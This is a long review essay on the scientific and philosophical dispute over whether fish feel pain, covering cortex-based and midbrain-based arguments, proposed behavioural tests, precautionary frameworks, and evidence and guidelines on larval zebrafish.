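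In *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes and Aquatic Invertebrates*, Diggles, Rose, Key and colleagues (2024) gave ten reasons for doubt and urged legislators to regulate only on the basis of scientifically validated welfare measures. They described themselves as supporters of animal welfare, and Rose and Key have both said that people can have reasons to look after fish without assuming that fish feel anything. Much of the review concerns how much evidence a law should require, and a reader could accept its high standard and still think that fish probably do feel pain.

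Key treats "fish do not feel pain" as the hypothesis that others must disprove. When most of the commentaries in *Animal Sentience* opposed his view, he replied that popular opinion does not settle scientific questions. He is right, but he chose where to place the burden of proof, as did Sneddon and her colleagues, who prefer the opposite rule.

### How far human pain depends on the cortex

Key holds that several cortical areas, all active in scans of people in pain, together generate the feeling of pain. *Pain and other feelings in humans and animals* (Damasio and Damasio, 2016) lists them as the two main areas for touch, the insula (a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain), the cingulate cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere, and parts of the prefrontal cortex.

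Marshall Devor, a pain researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, disputes this in *Where is pain in the brain?* (2016). He notes that the cerebellum is also active when people are in pain, yet damage to it does not remove pain and nobody thinks it produces the feeling. Activity in a scan may only mean that an area uses information about the injury. Devor therefore gives more weight to what happens when surgeons stimulate or remove the cortex than to scans.

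Stimulating the visual cortex of an awake patient reliably makes the patient see something, and stimulating the auditory cortex produces sound, but stimulating the cortex rarely causes pain. The neurosurgeons Wilder Penfield and Theodore Rasmussen got reports of pain at only about 1% of the sites they stimulated, although a large share of those sites lay in areas that scans link to pain. Later surgeons evoked pain at about 10% of sites in and around the rear of the insula. By contrast, stimulating the spinal cord, brainstem or thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, reliably evokes pain. Epileptic seizures often spread through the cortex but rarely begin with pain.

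Josef Parvizi and colleagues recorded from and stimulated the insula in 87 neurosurgical patients. The abstract of their 2026 preprint, listed by Stanford Health Care, describes a region at the upper rear of the insula that encodes injury and temperature signals from different parts of the body in an orderly way. The insula therefore receives detailed information about injury, but this does not settle whether it turns that information into a feeling, which Devor disputes.

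Damage to the cortex also rarely removes pain, contrary to what one would expect from Key's account. Strokes often destroy parts of these cortical areas but almost never leave people unable to feel pain, and some patients develop chronic pain afterwards. Surgeons tried to treat painful limbs by removing the corresponding cortical area, but gave this up because relief was at best temporary. In *Roles of the insular cortex in the modulation of pain* (Starr, Sawaki and colleagues, 2009), two people with extensive damage to the insula rated painful stimuli as more intense than healthy people of the same age did.

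The results make it unlikely that any single cortical area is necessary for pain. Key could still be right about the cortex as a whole, since he describes a network of areas, and other parts might compensate for a missing one. Devor answers that if pain depended on precise coordination across many areas, it should be easy to disrupt, but it is remarkably hard to disrupt. The decisive case would be a person who had lost the entire cortex, but that person could not tell anyone whether they were in pain.

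### Locating a pain and minding it

In his commentary *Cortex necessary for pain — but not in sense that matters*, Adam Shriver, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes the unpleasantness of pain from the information it gives about where an injury is and what kind it is. He argues that the cortex may be necessary for the information but not for the unpleasantness, and that an animal's welfare depends mainly on the unpleasantness. He adds that nobody has identified a behaviour that the cortical pain areas make possible in mammals and that fish lack.

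Pain can hurt even when the person does not recognise the part of the body it is in. After a stroke on the right side of the brain, a person may deny that their left arm belongs to them. Devor reports that if a doctor applies a painful stimulus to that arm, the person winces, pulls it away and says that it hurts.

Other patients complicate this distinction. After surgeons cut connections in the prefrontal cortex or destroyed part of the cingulate cortex, people with chronic pain said that it hurt as much as ever but that they no longer cared. These operations seem to affect the unpleasantness of pain, which might not need the cortex on Shriver's account. In later work, Key and the philosopher Deborah Brown define pain as an unpleasant feeling, so by their definition such patients are not in pain.

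However, an operation can reduce the unpleasantness of pain without removing its source. Devor cites a 2015 report on a patient whose emotional awareness of pain was intact despite extensive damage on both sides of the brain to the insula, the cingulate cortex and the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. *Latest neuroscience research adds further weight to the argument*, a publisher's account of the 2021 paper *Against Neo-Cartesianism*, reports that patients with rare brain damage show that areas once thought necessary for pain are not. The paper concludes that missing cortical areas are not definitive proof that fish feel no pain, a modest and well-supported claim.

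Damasio and Damasio suggest that the goodness or badness of a feeling arises below the cortex. They think it reflects how well the body is doing, and that the brain probably assembles it from chemical signals in the blood, nerve signals, and cell groups in the brainstem and hypothalamus. They studied a patient who still had feelings after losing the insula on both sides. They also say that fish may feel no pain, but that Key has not shown it. Their objection to his mechanism seems right. Spreading and amplifying a signal through the cortex might explain why a person notices an injury, but not why it feels bad.

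### What the wiring of the cortex is supposed to do

Key's 2015 paper explains why he thinks the structure of the cortex matters. The human cortex has about 200 areas, each with its own function. More than a dozen deal with vision, and they are active together and exchange signals. When experimenters use a magnetic pulse to disrupt the signals returning to the first visual area, they also disrupt the person's awareness of the image. Key believes this two-way signalling binds separate features into one experience.

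Many areas also contain maps, in which neighbouring patches of skin send signals to neighbouring patches of cortex, so the brain can tell where a stimulus is. Heat and pinpricks activate partly separate places in the insula and the second touch area, which may be how people tell a burn from a stab.

The cells in each cortical area lie in layers. Signals from the thalamus arrive mainly in the fourth layer, and signals from other cortical areas mainly in the layers above it. This layering helps growing fibres connect to the right cells and keeps different kinds of input apart. Mice that lack the gene Pax6 in the cortex develop abnormal layers and have neurological deficits.

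Columns of neurons run through the layers of the cortex. In primates, a column is about 0.4 millimetres wide, and its neurons respond to the same kind of stimulus from the same place. Each column is made up of smaller units of 80 to 100 neurons. A signal passes from the fourth layer up to the second and third, down to the fifth, and then back up. Key thinks this loop makes the signal stand out from background noise, and that connections between columns and between areas of the cortex then spread it widely enough for the animal to feel it.

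All of this helps a brain tell one stimulus from another, but Key needs the stronger claim that without such precision there is no feeling at all. He argues that the fish pallium processes signals too diffusely for distinct sensations to emerge. But a stomach ache is often hard to locate or describe, and it is no less unpleasant as a result. The Tennessee zoologist Vladimir Dinets argues in *No cortex, no cry* (2016) that because a fish has no hands to scratch a wound or pull out a parasite, it might benefit from a pain that made it flee even if it could not tell where the injury was.

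### Birds, babies and the fish pallium

Sneddon and Leach consider it inconsistent that Key doesn't deny that birds can feel pain, since birds have no layered cortex like a mammal's. Key answers in *Going beyond just-so stories* (2016) that his critics have simplified his view, which requires certain features or their equivalents, and that birds appear to have several of them. Separate regions of the bird pallium act like cortical layers, with circuits resembling columns running across them. Calabrese and Woolley found in 2015 that the auditory region of the bird pallium processes sound in stages much like those in a mammal's auditory cortex.

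Later anatomical work has supported Key's view of birds. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a 2026 review, describes repeated column-like circuits in the pallium of pigeons and barn owls, but adds that these circuits don't establish that birds feel as mammals do.

But this reply weakens the case that fish do not feel pain. If an equivalent of the layered cortex is enough for pain, the lack of a layered cortex does not rule it out, and Key has to show that fish have no equivalent. He describes a fish pallium of five regions, with visual signals spread across it in no clear map and no evidence of the small repeated circuits found in the cortex. This argument rests partly on an absence of evidence. Anatomists recognised the layer-like arrangement of the bird pallium only after they had revised their understanding of the bird brain, and they could revise their understanding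 of the fish brain too.

Helmut Segner raised the objection about infants in the title of his commentary, *Why babies do not feel pain*. A newborn's cortex has layers, but many of its connections are still immature. If feeling required a mature cortex, a newborn would feel little or nothing, which few doctors now believe. Key could reply that a newborn has an early form of every feature on his list. He would then have to say how much of each is enough, but his 2015 paper sets no threshold.

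According to Dinets, Key's method would also imply that fish cannot learn or pay attention, because mammals use the cortex for both. Striedter (2016), in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*, points out that a fish can swim without the front of its brain, whereas damage to the motor cortex paralyses a primate. Perhaps fish likewise feel pain using parts of the brain that are not enough to produce pain in humans.

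Key replies that all vertebrates produce rhythmic movement with similar circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord. A dog or cat with a severed spinal cord can still make stepping movements if a harness supports it. Key is right about the rhythm, but humans need the cortex to control their walking, while fish don't need one to swim. Locomotion therefore came to depend more on the cortex in one group of vertebrates, as Striedter proposes pain did.

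### The midbrain as a source of experience

Key objects that critics who place fish pain in "other brain regions" treat those regions as black boxes. He asks which circuit in a fish's brainstem performs the function he assigns to the cortex. The objection is fair to many of the commentaries, but the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker had proposed a candidate in 2007.

Merker argues that the upper brainstem, including the midbrain, can support experience without a cortex. A moving animal has to combine information about its surroundings, its body's needs and its possible actions, and it can take only one course of action at a time. The tectum maps the surroundings, and nearby structures carry drives such as hunger and fear. According to Merker, the midbrain combines these into a single, simplified scene centred on the animal. He considers having that scene a basic form of experience, to which the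 cortex adds detail.

Part of his evidence comes from children born with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres. Some of them smile, cry, recognise familiar people and show preferences. Devor adds that damage to small sites below the cortex can abolish consciousness, while people can lose large areas of cortex and remain conscious.

Neither finding proves that the midbrain produces experience. Some cortex often survives in hydranencephaly, and Rose would say that an unconscious brainstem can produce smiles and tears. A small site whose failure abolishes consciousness may only keep the rest of the brain awake, without producing experience itself.

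Key accepts that the tectum has layers and column-like units in some fish, but says it lacks the long-range and feedback connections that consciousness requires. He takes this requirement from the cortex, so his argument assumes that consciousness needs cortex-like connections, which is the point in dispute. He also notes that fish without a tectum still startle, but startle is a fast hindbrain reflex, so its survival has little bearing on whether the tectum contributes to feeling. In *Drawing the line on pain*, Merker (2016) accuses Key of committing too early to a cortex-centred view of consciousness and of repeated failures of scholarship.

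Stuart Derbyshire, a psychologist and one of the few commentators who supported Key, grants part of Merker's case. In *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain* (2016), he accepts that circuits below the cortex might give a fish an immediate, raw kind of pain. He thinks the cortex is clearly necessary only for pain that the animal explicitly knows it has. If raw pain is unpleasant, though, it would matter for the fish's welfare even if the fish did not know it was in pain.

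### From anatomy to computation

In 2018 Key changed the form of the argument. In *Designing Brains for Pain*, he and Deborah Brown ask which computations a nervous system must perform before it could feel anything, and then which wiring could perform them. The paper is mainly about molluscs.

Key and Brown begin with octopuses, which can learn by touch to reject an object if taking it brings an electric shock. After surgeons remove a small group of lobes called the inferior frontal system, an octopus no longer rejects the object. When the shock comes, it swims away still holding the object. They conclude that fleeing and learning depend on separate circuits, so neither is evidence that the octopus feels pain.

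They propose that a brain can be aware of a signal only if it monitors its own processing of that signal, and that it does this by prediction. Suppose an injury signal x enters a circuit that produces an output y, such as a withdrawal. A second circuit receives a copy of x, makes a prediction p1 of y, and uses the error, y − p1, to improve its predictions. A third circuit receives x and information from the other senses, makes a prediction p2 of p1, and learns from the error p1 − p2. Both predictions also feed back and adjust the original processing.

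Key and Brown compare this to a coal-fired power station. A computer model predicts the station's output from the coal going in, and human operators check the model using information it lacks, such as deliveries and market prices. The third circuit corresponds to the operators. Key and Brown regard its predictions as rudimentary awareness and as necessary for pain, but they do not claim that the predictions would feel like anything.

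Key and Brown claim only that both levels of prediction are necessary for feeling, so they aren't refuted by the fact that an engineer could write a program with both in an afternoon and few people would think it was in pain. But it is hard to show that nothing can feel without both levels, and their argument for this relies largely on treating awareness as a kind of self-monitoring. Merker and the Damasios think feeling is more basic than any knowledge a brain has of its own processing, so they have no reason to accept the requirement.

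The new version is fairer to animals with unfamiliar brains, because Key and Brown accept that different circuits could perform the same computation. They illustrate their method with the left-right rhythm of swimming and walking. In leeches, fish and mammals, neurons that cross the midline inhibit one side of the body while the other contracts. Nematode worms produce the same alternation with a different circuit. Biologists found that exception because they could watch the worms move. Nobody can observe pain that directly, so an unusual circuit for pain would be much easier to miss.

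Key, Oressia Zalucki and Deborah Brown applied the argument to the fruit fly in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) and concluded that it cannot feel pain because its brain lacks the connections for stacked predictions. In *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience* (2022) they extended the requirement to all animals. A finished fish connectome could help to show whether fish have these connections. If Key is right about both the fly and the fish, the capacity for pain first appears in birds and mammals.

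## The view that the evidence does not settle the matter

Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, reviewed 43 responses to Key in *Animal Sentience* and found that 83% took no firm position on whether fish can feel pain. Brown saw a broad consensus in many of the same responses, but based this on how few of them supported Key.

Mason and Lavery, animal welfare researchers at the University of Guelph, are undecided. They work on a zebrafish welfare project and treat the fish as sentient, but they aren't convinced that anyone has strong evidence for this. People who look after laboratory fish have similar doubts. In interviews for *But It's Just a Fish*, a study of British laboratory aquariums, almost everyone who discussed the question was unsure to some degree whether fish feel pain, although British law in effect assumes that they do.

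Much has been written about fish sentience, but little of it tests whether fish are sentient. *A Kettle of Fish*, a review of articles published between 1990 and 2020, lists 470 references to emotions and other signs of sentience in fish. Only ten of them explored whether the fish had the trait in question, and most of the rest assumed it. Eight of the ten were positive and two were inconclusive.

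### Tests that a severed spinal cord can pass

Mason and Lavery argue that a response is poor evidence of feeling if something that feels nothing can produce it. They compare fish with plants, single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, and "decerebrate" mammals and birds, whose cerebral hemispheres have been surgically removed. They also include people who are unaware of a stimulus, for instance because they are asleep or it appeared too briefly to notice. They call all of these "S.P.U.D. subjects". They say a sceptic could accept that fish show every response these subjects show and still think fish are not sentient.

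The effect of painkillers fails this test. Morphine weakens the tail-flick reflex of rats with a severed spinal cord. Mimosa leaves, which fold when touched, react less to a lit match after being sprayed with lidocaine. Mason and Lavery conclude that a painkiller's effect on a fish cannot be used to distinguish pain from nociception. This conclusion seems too broad for the trout, whose lip-rubbing is closer to the paw-licking of Matthies and Franklin's rats than to a tail-flick. Morphine reduced the paw-licking only in rats with an intact forebrain.

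Mason and Lavery also discount changes in behaviour that depend on hunger, since decerebrate rats take in more sugar solution when they are short of food. This parallel is weaker than it looks, because the rats only fed more eagerly, whereas the hungry goldfish that went back to a place where they got shocks had to weigh food against avoiding the shocks.

Simple learning most clearly fails to show that an animal feels pain. *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, jerks backwards at a vibration alone after experimenters have paired the vibration with a shock. Decerebrate cats learned which of two tones came before a shock, and learned the reverse when the experimenters swapped the tones. Sleeping people can also learn to link one stimulus with another. Rats with a severed spinal cord learn to hold up a hind leg to avoid shocks to the foot, and then learn faster with the other leg.

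On these grounds, Mason and Lavery reject the strongest result for fish pain, in which injured zebrafish moved to a bare chamber that contained a painkiller, because they regard it as ordinary conditioning. The closest parallel they offer is a protozoan that learned to avoid bright places where it had received shocks. That is much simpler than learning that a disliked place brings relief from a lasting injury.

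A response that can occur without feeling may still be more likely in an animal that feels pain. Suppose an animal that feels pain is r times as likely to show some response as an animal that doesn't. Seeing the response then multiplies the odds that the animal feels pain by r. Mason and Lavery say that a list of such responses has little or no value however long it is, which is correct if r is 1 for every item. If r were 1.5 for each of ten independent responses, the ten together would multiply the odds by almost 58. Sneddon's practice of looking for several signs together makes sense only if r is above 1. Nobody has measured r, and the signs are far from independent, because one nociceptive system drives most of them. Together they would therefore multiply the odds by much less than 58, though possibly still by more than 1.

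The decerebrate animals are the weakest comparison. Mason and Lavery assume that a mammal without its cerebrum feels nothing, and they acknowledge that some scientists disagree. The operation can spare the superior colliculi, the mammalian counterpart of the optic tectum and part of the midbrain system that Merker thinks supports experience. If he is right, some of the decerebrate rats may have been in pain, and we can't use their behaviour to learn what an unfeeling animal can do. The comparisons with spinal cords and unaware people don't have this problem, so the case against using simple learning as evidence of pain is stronger than the case against using responses that only decerebrate animals have shown.

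### Tests that might separate feeling from reflex

Mason and Lavery think that some abilities, including learning an entirely new action, may need feeling. A rat with a severed spinal cord only adjusts a reflex it already has. Decerebrate rats could not learn to climb onto a platform to get out of a tank of water, but rats that had lost only the cortex could. If this kind of learning does need feeling, rats can feel without a cortex, which would be a problem for Key's argument.

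Fish can learn new actions. Goldfish have learned to bump a lever for food, and Siamese fighting fish to swim through hoops for the chance to display to a rival. In one experiment, goldfish jumped a hurdle to switch a set of lights from a pattern that predicted a shock to one that did not. If such learning turns out to require rewards and punishments that the animal feels, then at least some fish are sentient.

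Mason and Lavery propose testing in people whether learning a new action requires feeling. A volunteer would get a lever, a button and a switch, with almost no instructions. One control would trigger a pleasant cue that the volunteer could not consciously detect, such as a smiling face hidden by another image. Another would trigger an unpleasant cue, and the third would do nothing. If volunteers came to prefer the first control without knowing why, that would mean learning a new action does not require feeling. A failure to learn would be harder to interpret, because the undetectable cues may have been too weak to produce learning.

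Bowers (2016), in *Devaluation as a strategy to address behaviourally whether fish feel*, suggested another approach, the devaluation test. The experimenter trains an animal to work for a food, lets it eat its fill of that food, and then checks whether it works less hard. Even this test might not show whether fish feel. Mason and Lavery cite an experiment in which images of food that people could not consciously see changed how hard they worked, depending on what they had already eaten. But those people were following instructions, and nobody knows whether they could have learned the task from unseen rewards alone.

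Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, can recognise themselves in a mirror. Mason and Lavery count this as strong evidence that the wrasse consciously see and sense their own bodies, but not that they feel pain. To test for pain, they suggest a version of the mirror test with a "biting parasite". The experimenter would put two different marks on the fish's head, where it could see them only in the mirror, and make one of them irritating. Later the experimenter would put the same marks, now both harmless, on the tail, which the fish can see directly, and check whether it reacts differently to the one that had been irritating. But a fish might pass without feeling pain, because linking a mark with an irritation is the sort of conditioning that Mason and Lavery have already ruled out as evidence of pain.

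Their most promising idea is to have animals report their own states. Experimenters have trained rats to press one lever when they have an alcohol hangover and another when they don't. The rats also pressed the hangover lever during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour shift in their daily cycle. Rats trained to signal the effects of an anxiety-inducing drug pressed the lever for that drug when they met a cat. A hangover and a shift in daily cycle have little chemistry in common, so the rats were apparently responding to something like how they felt.

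Mason and Lavery think similar results in fish could be highly persuasive. To rule out unconscious guessing, they would require more than 90% correct answers, since unaware subjects reach 60 or 70% at best. They would also penalise wrong answers and let the animal decline to answer. A sceptic could still say that an unconscious signal might be strong enough to give 90%, but would then have to explain why unaware people never score that high.

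### Whether the two camps can settle it

Stevens, the fish physiologist who helped carry out the failed repeat of the trout experiment, writes in his reply to Key that the question of whether fish feel pain is unlikely to be answered. One reason he gives is that those who say fish feel pain lack training in neurophysiology and anatomy, while those who deny it, like Key, lack training in the philosophy of consciousness. The other is that nobody has established which parts of the nervous system produce consciousness in any animal, including humans.

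The first reason is unfair to Sneddon, who recorded from trout nociceptors, and researchers can make up for a lack of training by collaborating, as Key later did with the philosopher Deborah Brown. The second reason is more serious because both camps reason from humans. According to Brown, the commentators Haikonen, Manzotti and Seth also thought it far too early to judge whether other animals feel pain when scientists don't yet understand human pain.

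Stevens leans toward doubting that fish feel pain. He called Key's article excellent and co-wrote the 2014 critique with Rose. Despite his doubts, he also worked with Lavery on a 2020 scientific review for Canada's code of practice on the treatment of farmed salmon and trout.

### Acting without an answer

Key warned that a precautionary approach to fish would harm the fishing industry. Jones (2016) replied in *Fish sentience and the precautionary principle* that precaution means weighing the risk of harm against the cost and feasibility of preventing it. He thinks the evidence favours fish sentience, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Fishers catch between 970 billion and 2.7 trillion wild fish a year. Jones describes this as at least twelve times the human population, but the lower figure is about 130 times the population, so the potential harm is larger than he claimed. Any rule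 covering that many fish would also be expensive, and Jones doesn't say which precautions would be worth the cost.

Other writers also leave this open. Knutsson and Munthe (2017), in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, point out that writers on animals often appeal to "the benefit of the doubt" or to a precautionary principle they never specify. The philosopher Jonathan Birch tried to be more exact in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017). As Jones summarised it, Birch's version had one rule for how much scientific evidence is enough and another for what lawmakers should do once that standard is met.

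Birch later led the review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives that persuaded the British government to include them in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. His fullest account, *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), calls an animal or other system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. A system that does not meet this standard, but might after more research and is at risk from human activity, is an "investigation priority". In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch recommends asking which of these labels applies, if either, instead of whether the system is sentient.

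Birch decides what counts as a realistic possibility by setting out five positions that he thinks everyone should take seriously, whichever they favour. The last column of the table below applies them to adult fish.

| What sentience requires | Would adult fish be sentient? |
|---|---|
| Brain mechanisms found only in primates | No |
| Mechanisms found only in the mammalian cortex | No |
| The cortex in mammals, or something that does the same job in other animals | Depends on what the fish brain can do |
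| The midbrain and connected structures, in vertebrates only | Probably |
| The midbrain, or something that does the same job in invertebrates | Probably |

Birch puts Key in the second row. That fits Key's 2015 paper better than his later work, which allows for equivalents of the cortex but still excludes fish. Birch doesn't assign probabilities to the five positions. Someone who divided their belief equally among them would put the chance that adult fish are sentient at roughly 40 to 60%, depending on whether the third row includes fish. An equal division is arbitrary, but it shows that the estimate depends heavily on how plausible one finds the idea that the midbrain can support sentience.

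It also explains how Birch can call fish sentience candidates without relying on the experiments that Mason and Lavery reject. In his view, a working midbrain is enough to make sentience a realistic possibility. He concludes that all adult vertebrates are candidates, and that further research on vertebrates should concentrate on juveniles and larvae.

Candidates are not automatically entitled to any particular protection. Birch asks for precautions in proportion to the risk, judged by four tests. A precaution must be permissible in principle, reduce the risk enough, go no further than is reasonably necessary, and be consistent with how people handle similar cases. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to apply the tests, with scientists advising on the evidence. For a crab, the obvious precaution to discuss is stunning it before boiling.

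One objection to precaution is that it has no natural stopping point. Nobody can prove that a dust mite feels nothing, so anyone who must protect every animal that might be sentient would have to protect dust mites too. Birch agrees that "inability to conclusively rule out" sentience is too low a bar, because it would exclude nothing. He requires positive evidence, and he doesn't count theories that lack serious evidence, such as the theory that a spinal cord can feel by itself. Even if dust mites became candidates for sentience, he adds, people might decide that there is no proportionate way to help them.

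This reply works against the dust mite example, but where to draw the line is still a matter of judgement. Birch acknowledges that deciding what would be irresponsible to ignore involves values as well as science. Mason and Lavery are less careful to set a limit. For practices that risk extreme pain, they suggest asking "are we sure it is not [sentient]?", which comes close to the standard Birch rejects.

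They also try to reassure people who worry about the cost by showing that meat production in the European Union did not fall after the Lisbon Treaty recognised animals as sentient in 2009. The figures cover only cattle, pigs, sheep and goats, so they are weak evidence about fishing. Steady production could also mean that the treaty changed little for the animals.

### Where the camps part

Key starts from the brain structures that humans seem to need for pain, and Sneddon from behaviour that people would take as pain in a mammal. Mason and Lavery accept neither kind of evidence until someone has checked it against what people report feeling. The division is not neat, since Rose bases much of his scepticism on how hooked fish behave, and Birch counts fish as candidates for sentience largely because of their anatomy. But these different starting points explain why new evidence so rarely changes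 anyone's mind. If a complete map of a fish's brain showed that it lacked the circuits Key requires, the map would strengthen his case without changing the behaviour Sneddon observed in trout.

Experiments have the best chance of narrowing the dispute over which tests separate feeling from reflex. Sneddon accepts an injured fish's search for a painkiller as evidence of pain. Mason and Lavery do not, though they would take a well-controlled self-report seriously. Rose accepts hardly any behaviour as evidence. If experiments showed that people cannot learn a new action from rewards they do not consciously feel, Mason and Lavery would have grounds to accept some fish as sentient, and Rose and Key would have to explain why the same inference fails for a goldfish.

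The burden of proof can fall differently for what to believe about fish pain and for how to treat fish. Sneddon and her colleagues would assume that fish feel pain until someone disproves it, while Key would assume that they don't. Mason and Lavery hold that nobody has shown that fish feel pain, but that people should protect them in the meantime. Key and Rose could accept most of that without changing their minds about fish pain, since both say there are other reasons to look after fish. They would still disagree with Birch about how much a fishing company or a laboratory should spend to guard against pain that may not exist.

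## What a zebrafish can feel at five to seven days

The trout, goldfish and zebrafish in the best-known pain experiments were all well past the larval stage. At five to seven days after fertilization, much of a zebrafish's forebrain has yet to grow. If adult fish feel pain, the larva might feel it too, or it might have an adult's reflexes before it can feel anything. In the second case, a model of its brain would reproduce only the reflexes.

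### Detecting harm

Larvae detect harm. According to Ohnesorge and colleagues, water above 30 °C is aversive to them, and biologists treat 34 °C as the point at which heat becomes noxious. Larvae also react to mustard oil, which opens a channel called Trpa1 in their nociceptors. They don't react to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, even at high concentrations. The zebrafish version of the capsaicin receptor seems to lack the site where the molecule attaches, so the missing reaction is little evidence about whether larvae can detect injury.

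Injury also changes gene activity in a larva's cells. Diluted acetic acid doubled the activity of *ptgs2a* within half an hour. The human counterpart of this gene makes an enzyme that drugs like ibuprofen block. The increase is good evidence of tissue damage, but it could also happen in an animal that felt nothing. In another experiment, larvae of 5 dpf swam badly after five seconds in water at 45 °C and recovered over the next few days. The heat had destroyed some of their nerve fibres, which would explain the bad swimming whether or not the larvae felt pain.

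Nociceptive signals reach the front half of the larva's brain. Ohnesorge and colleagues describe an experiment in which stimuli that open Trpa1 activated oxytocin-releasing neurons in the hypothalamus. When the experimenters switched on these neurons directly, without any injury, the larvae made the same kind of defensive movements. In vertebrates the hypothalamus helps control hunger, stress and other bodily needs, so the finding partly meets Sneddon's requirement that injury signals reach regions that govern motivation. However, a pathway from the skin to the hypothalamus and back to the tail could still work as a long reflex.

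Ohnesorge and colleagues also say that other researchers have traced stress and fear in zebrafish to the habenula. In mammals, habenula activity rises when an animal gives up trying to escape a shock it can't avoid. Giving up is more informative than a tail flick, because the shock stays the same while the animal's response changes. If a larva's habenula became more active as it stopped trying to escape, that would look like a change in motivation. An experimenter would still have to rule out tiredness and habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus, which larvae already show at 4 dpf.

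### Acid and painkillers at five days

Sneddon's group, then at the University of Liverpool, ran a large experiment to test whether larvae respond to acid as adults do and whether stress masks the response. In *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety on the nociceptive responses*, Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and colleagues (2017) put 5 dpf larvae in individual wells of a 25-well plate, left them for half an hour, and filmed them for ten minutes before and ten minutes after a treatment. Software tracked how fast each larva swam and how much of the time it was active. Each treatment used ten groups of 25 larvae, and the group was the unit of analysis, which avoids counting one fish several times.

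The main treatment was 0.1% acetic acid in the water, at least four times the concentration used in the other larval studies that Ohnesorge and colleagues list. Some larvae had the local anaesthetic lidocaine in their water from the start. Others first spent a minute out of water, ten minutes in alarm substance (an extract of fish skin that warns other fish of a predator), or ten minutes in caffeine, which the team expected to make them anxious. Separate groups received each stressor without acid.

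Lopez-Luna and colleagues report that larvae in acid swam faster than before but were active for less of the time. Larvae in lidocaine did not change in speed or time spent active. The acid also had no detectable effect on larvae that had already been exposed to air, alarm substance or caffeine. The researchers suggest that stress and fear switch on a system that dampens nociception in larvae, as they appear to do in adult fish.

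In their abstract, however, Lopez-Luna and colleagues report that acid lowered both speed and activity. This is probably a mistake, because they report an increase in speed in both the results and the discussion, where they add that nobody had described one in fish before. The paper is also inconsistent about etomidate, a drug that blocks the stress hormone cortisol. According to the text of the results, it did not change the response to air exposure, but according to the table and the discussion, it prevented that response.

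The statistics are a bigger problem. Lopez-Luna and colleagues compared treated and untreated larvae with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the groups together to give a number, U. With ten groups on each side, U is 0 if the two sets don't overlap and about 50 if the treatment made no difference. For time spent active, they report U = 38 and P < 0.001 for larvae in acid. Elsewhere they report the same U with P = 0.39 for larvae that also had lidocaine, and 0.39 is the correct value for U = 38 with groups of this number.

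The researchers compared the acid-exposed larvae with three sets of controls and, because they made so many comparisons, required P to be below 0.0031. Recalculating from their U values gives P of about 0.04, 0.06 and 0.015 for speed, and 0.39, 0.14 and 0.28 for time spent active, so none of the differences meets that threshold. The before-and-after comparisons also include a P value that doesn't match its test statistic. The paper reports P = 0.0014 for a Z score of −1.48 for time spent active, but the correct value is 0.14. The same table correctly gives P = 0.11 for a Z score of −1.58.

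Most of the paper's other P values match their test statistics, including those for larvae slowing down after a minute out of water. Only the raw data could show whether the acid experiment's P values or its U and Z values are wrong. If the U and Z values are right, the experiment gives weak evidence that acid made larvae swim faster and no real evidence that it made them less active. If they were misprinted and the P values are right, the effect is strong.

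The experiment's conclusions about painkillers and stress depend on whether the larvae responded to acid at all, because lidocaine can't relieve a response that wasn't there. The results also fit the stress explanation badly. Air exposure on its own made larvae slower and less active. If stress had only blocked the response to acid, larvae that had both treatments should still have looked stressed. Instead they swam much as they had at the start, as did larvae given alarm substance and then acid, even though each treatment disturbed larvae when given alone. The caffeine result is even harder to explain, because caffeine did nothing by itself, yet acid had no detectable effect after it.

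The lidocaine result is also weaker because no group received lidocaine alone. The drug was already in the water during the first recording, so numbing the larvae may have limited how much the measurements could change when the acid was added.

Other drug experiments on larvae are somewhat more convincing. In another study by Sneddon's group, acetic and citric acid changed the behaviour of larvae at 5 dpf, and painkillers reduced the change. According to the Animal Welfare Research Network's summary of the study, the larvae responded much as adults do. Electric shocks made larvae swim less, and the opioid buprenorphine restored their swimming. Ohnesorge and colleagues take this to mean that pain caused the change, but, as with morphine in adult fish, the result is just as compatible with nociception alone.

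Sneddon and colleagues extend their advice on pain relief to every zebrafish older than 5 dpf because larvae resemble adults. Lopez-Luna and colleagues use the same resemblance to propose larvae too young for legal protection as replacements for adults in pain research. But the more closely a larva's response resembles an adult's, the weaker the reason for treating the larva differently, even as it becomes a better replacement. Lopez-Luna and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and say that nobody can settle whether such larvae deserve protection without evidence on how their brains process injury, whether injury changes their later motivation and whether they learn to avoid injury.

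### The American claim that the circuitry is missing

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds that larvae this young can't feel pain. Its *Guidelines for Animal Study Proposals using Zebrafish*, revised in August 2026, apply to its own laboratories. They state that the brain circuits a larva would need for the "affective experience" of pain have "not yet developed" seven days after fertilization. "Affective" here means felt as good or bad.

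NIH first took this position in 2009. It argued that suffering requires a mind able to interpret a stimulus as aversive, that a larva in its first week shows only simple reflexes, and that learning, reward, social behaviour and fright appear later. It therefore listed bleach as an acceptable way to kill larvae at 4 to 7 days post-fertilization (dpf), reasoning that the procedure would not hurt them. The 2023 version referred to missing "brain structures" instead of circuitry and cited seven papers for the claim. The current version cites eleven. Bleach is still the listed method for larvae of 3 to 7 dpf, but killing a fish of 8 to 15 dpf takes two steps, and the first must make it unconscious.

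Nobody knows which circuit produces pain in older fish, so nobody can know that it is missing at 7 dpf. NIH's phrase "not yet developed" also implies that the circuit appears later and that older zebrafish therefore have what they need to feel pain, which Key would reject. None of the eleven papers has "pain" in its title. They deal mostly with forebrain growth, learning, social behaviour and drug preference.

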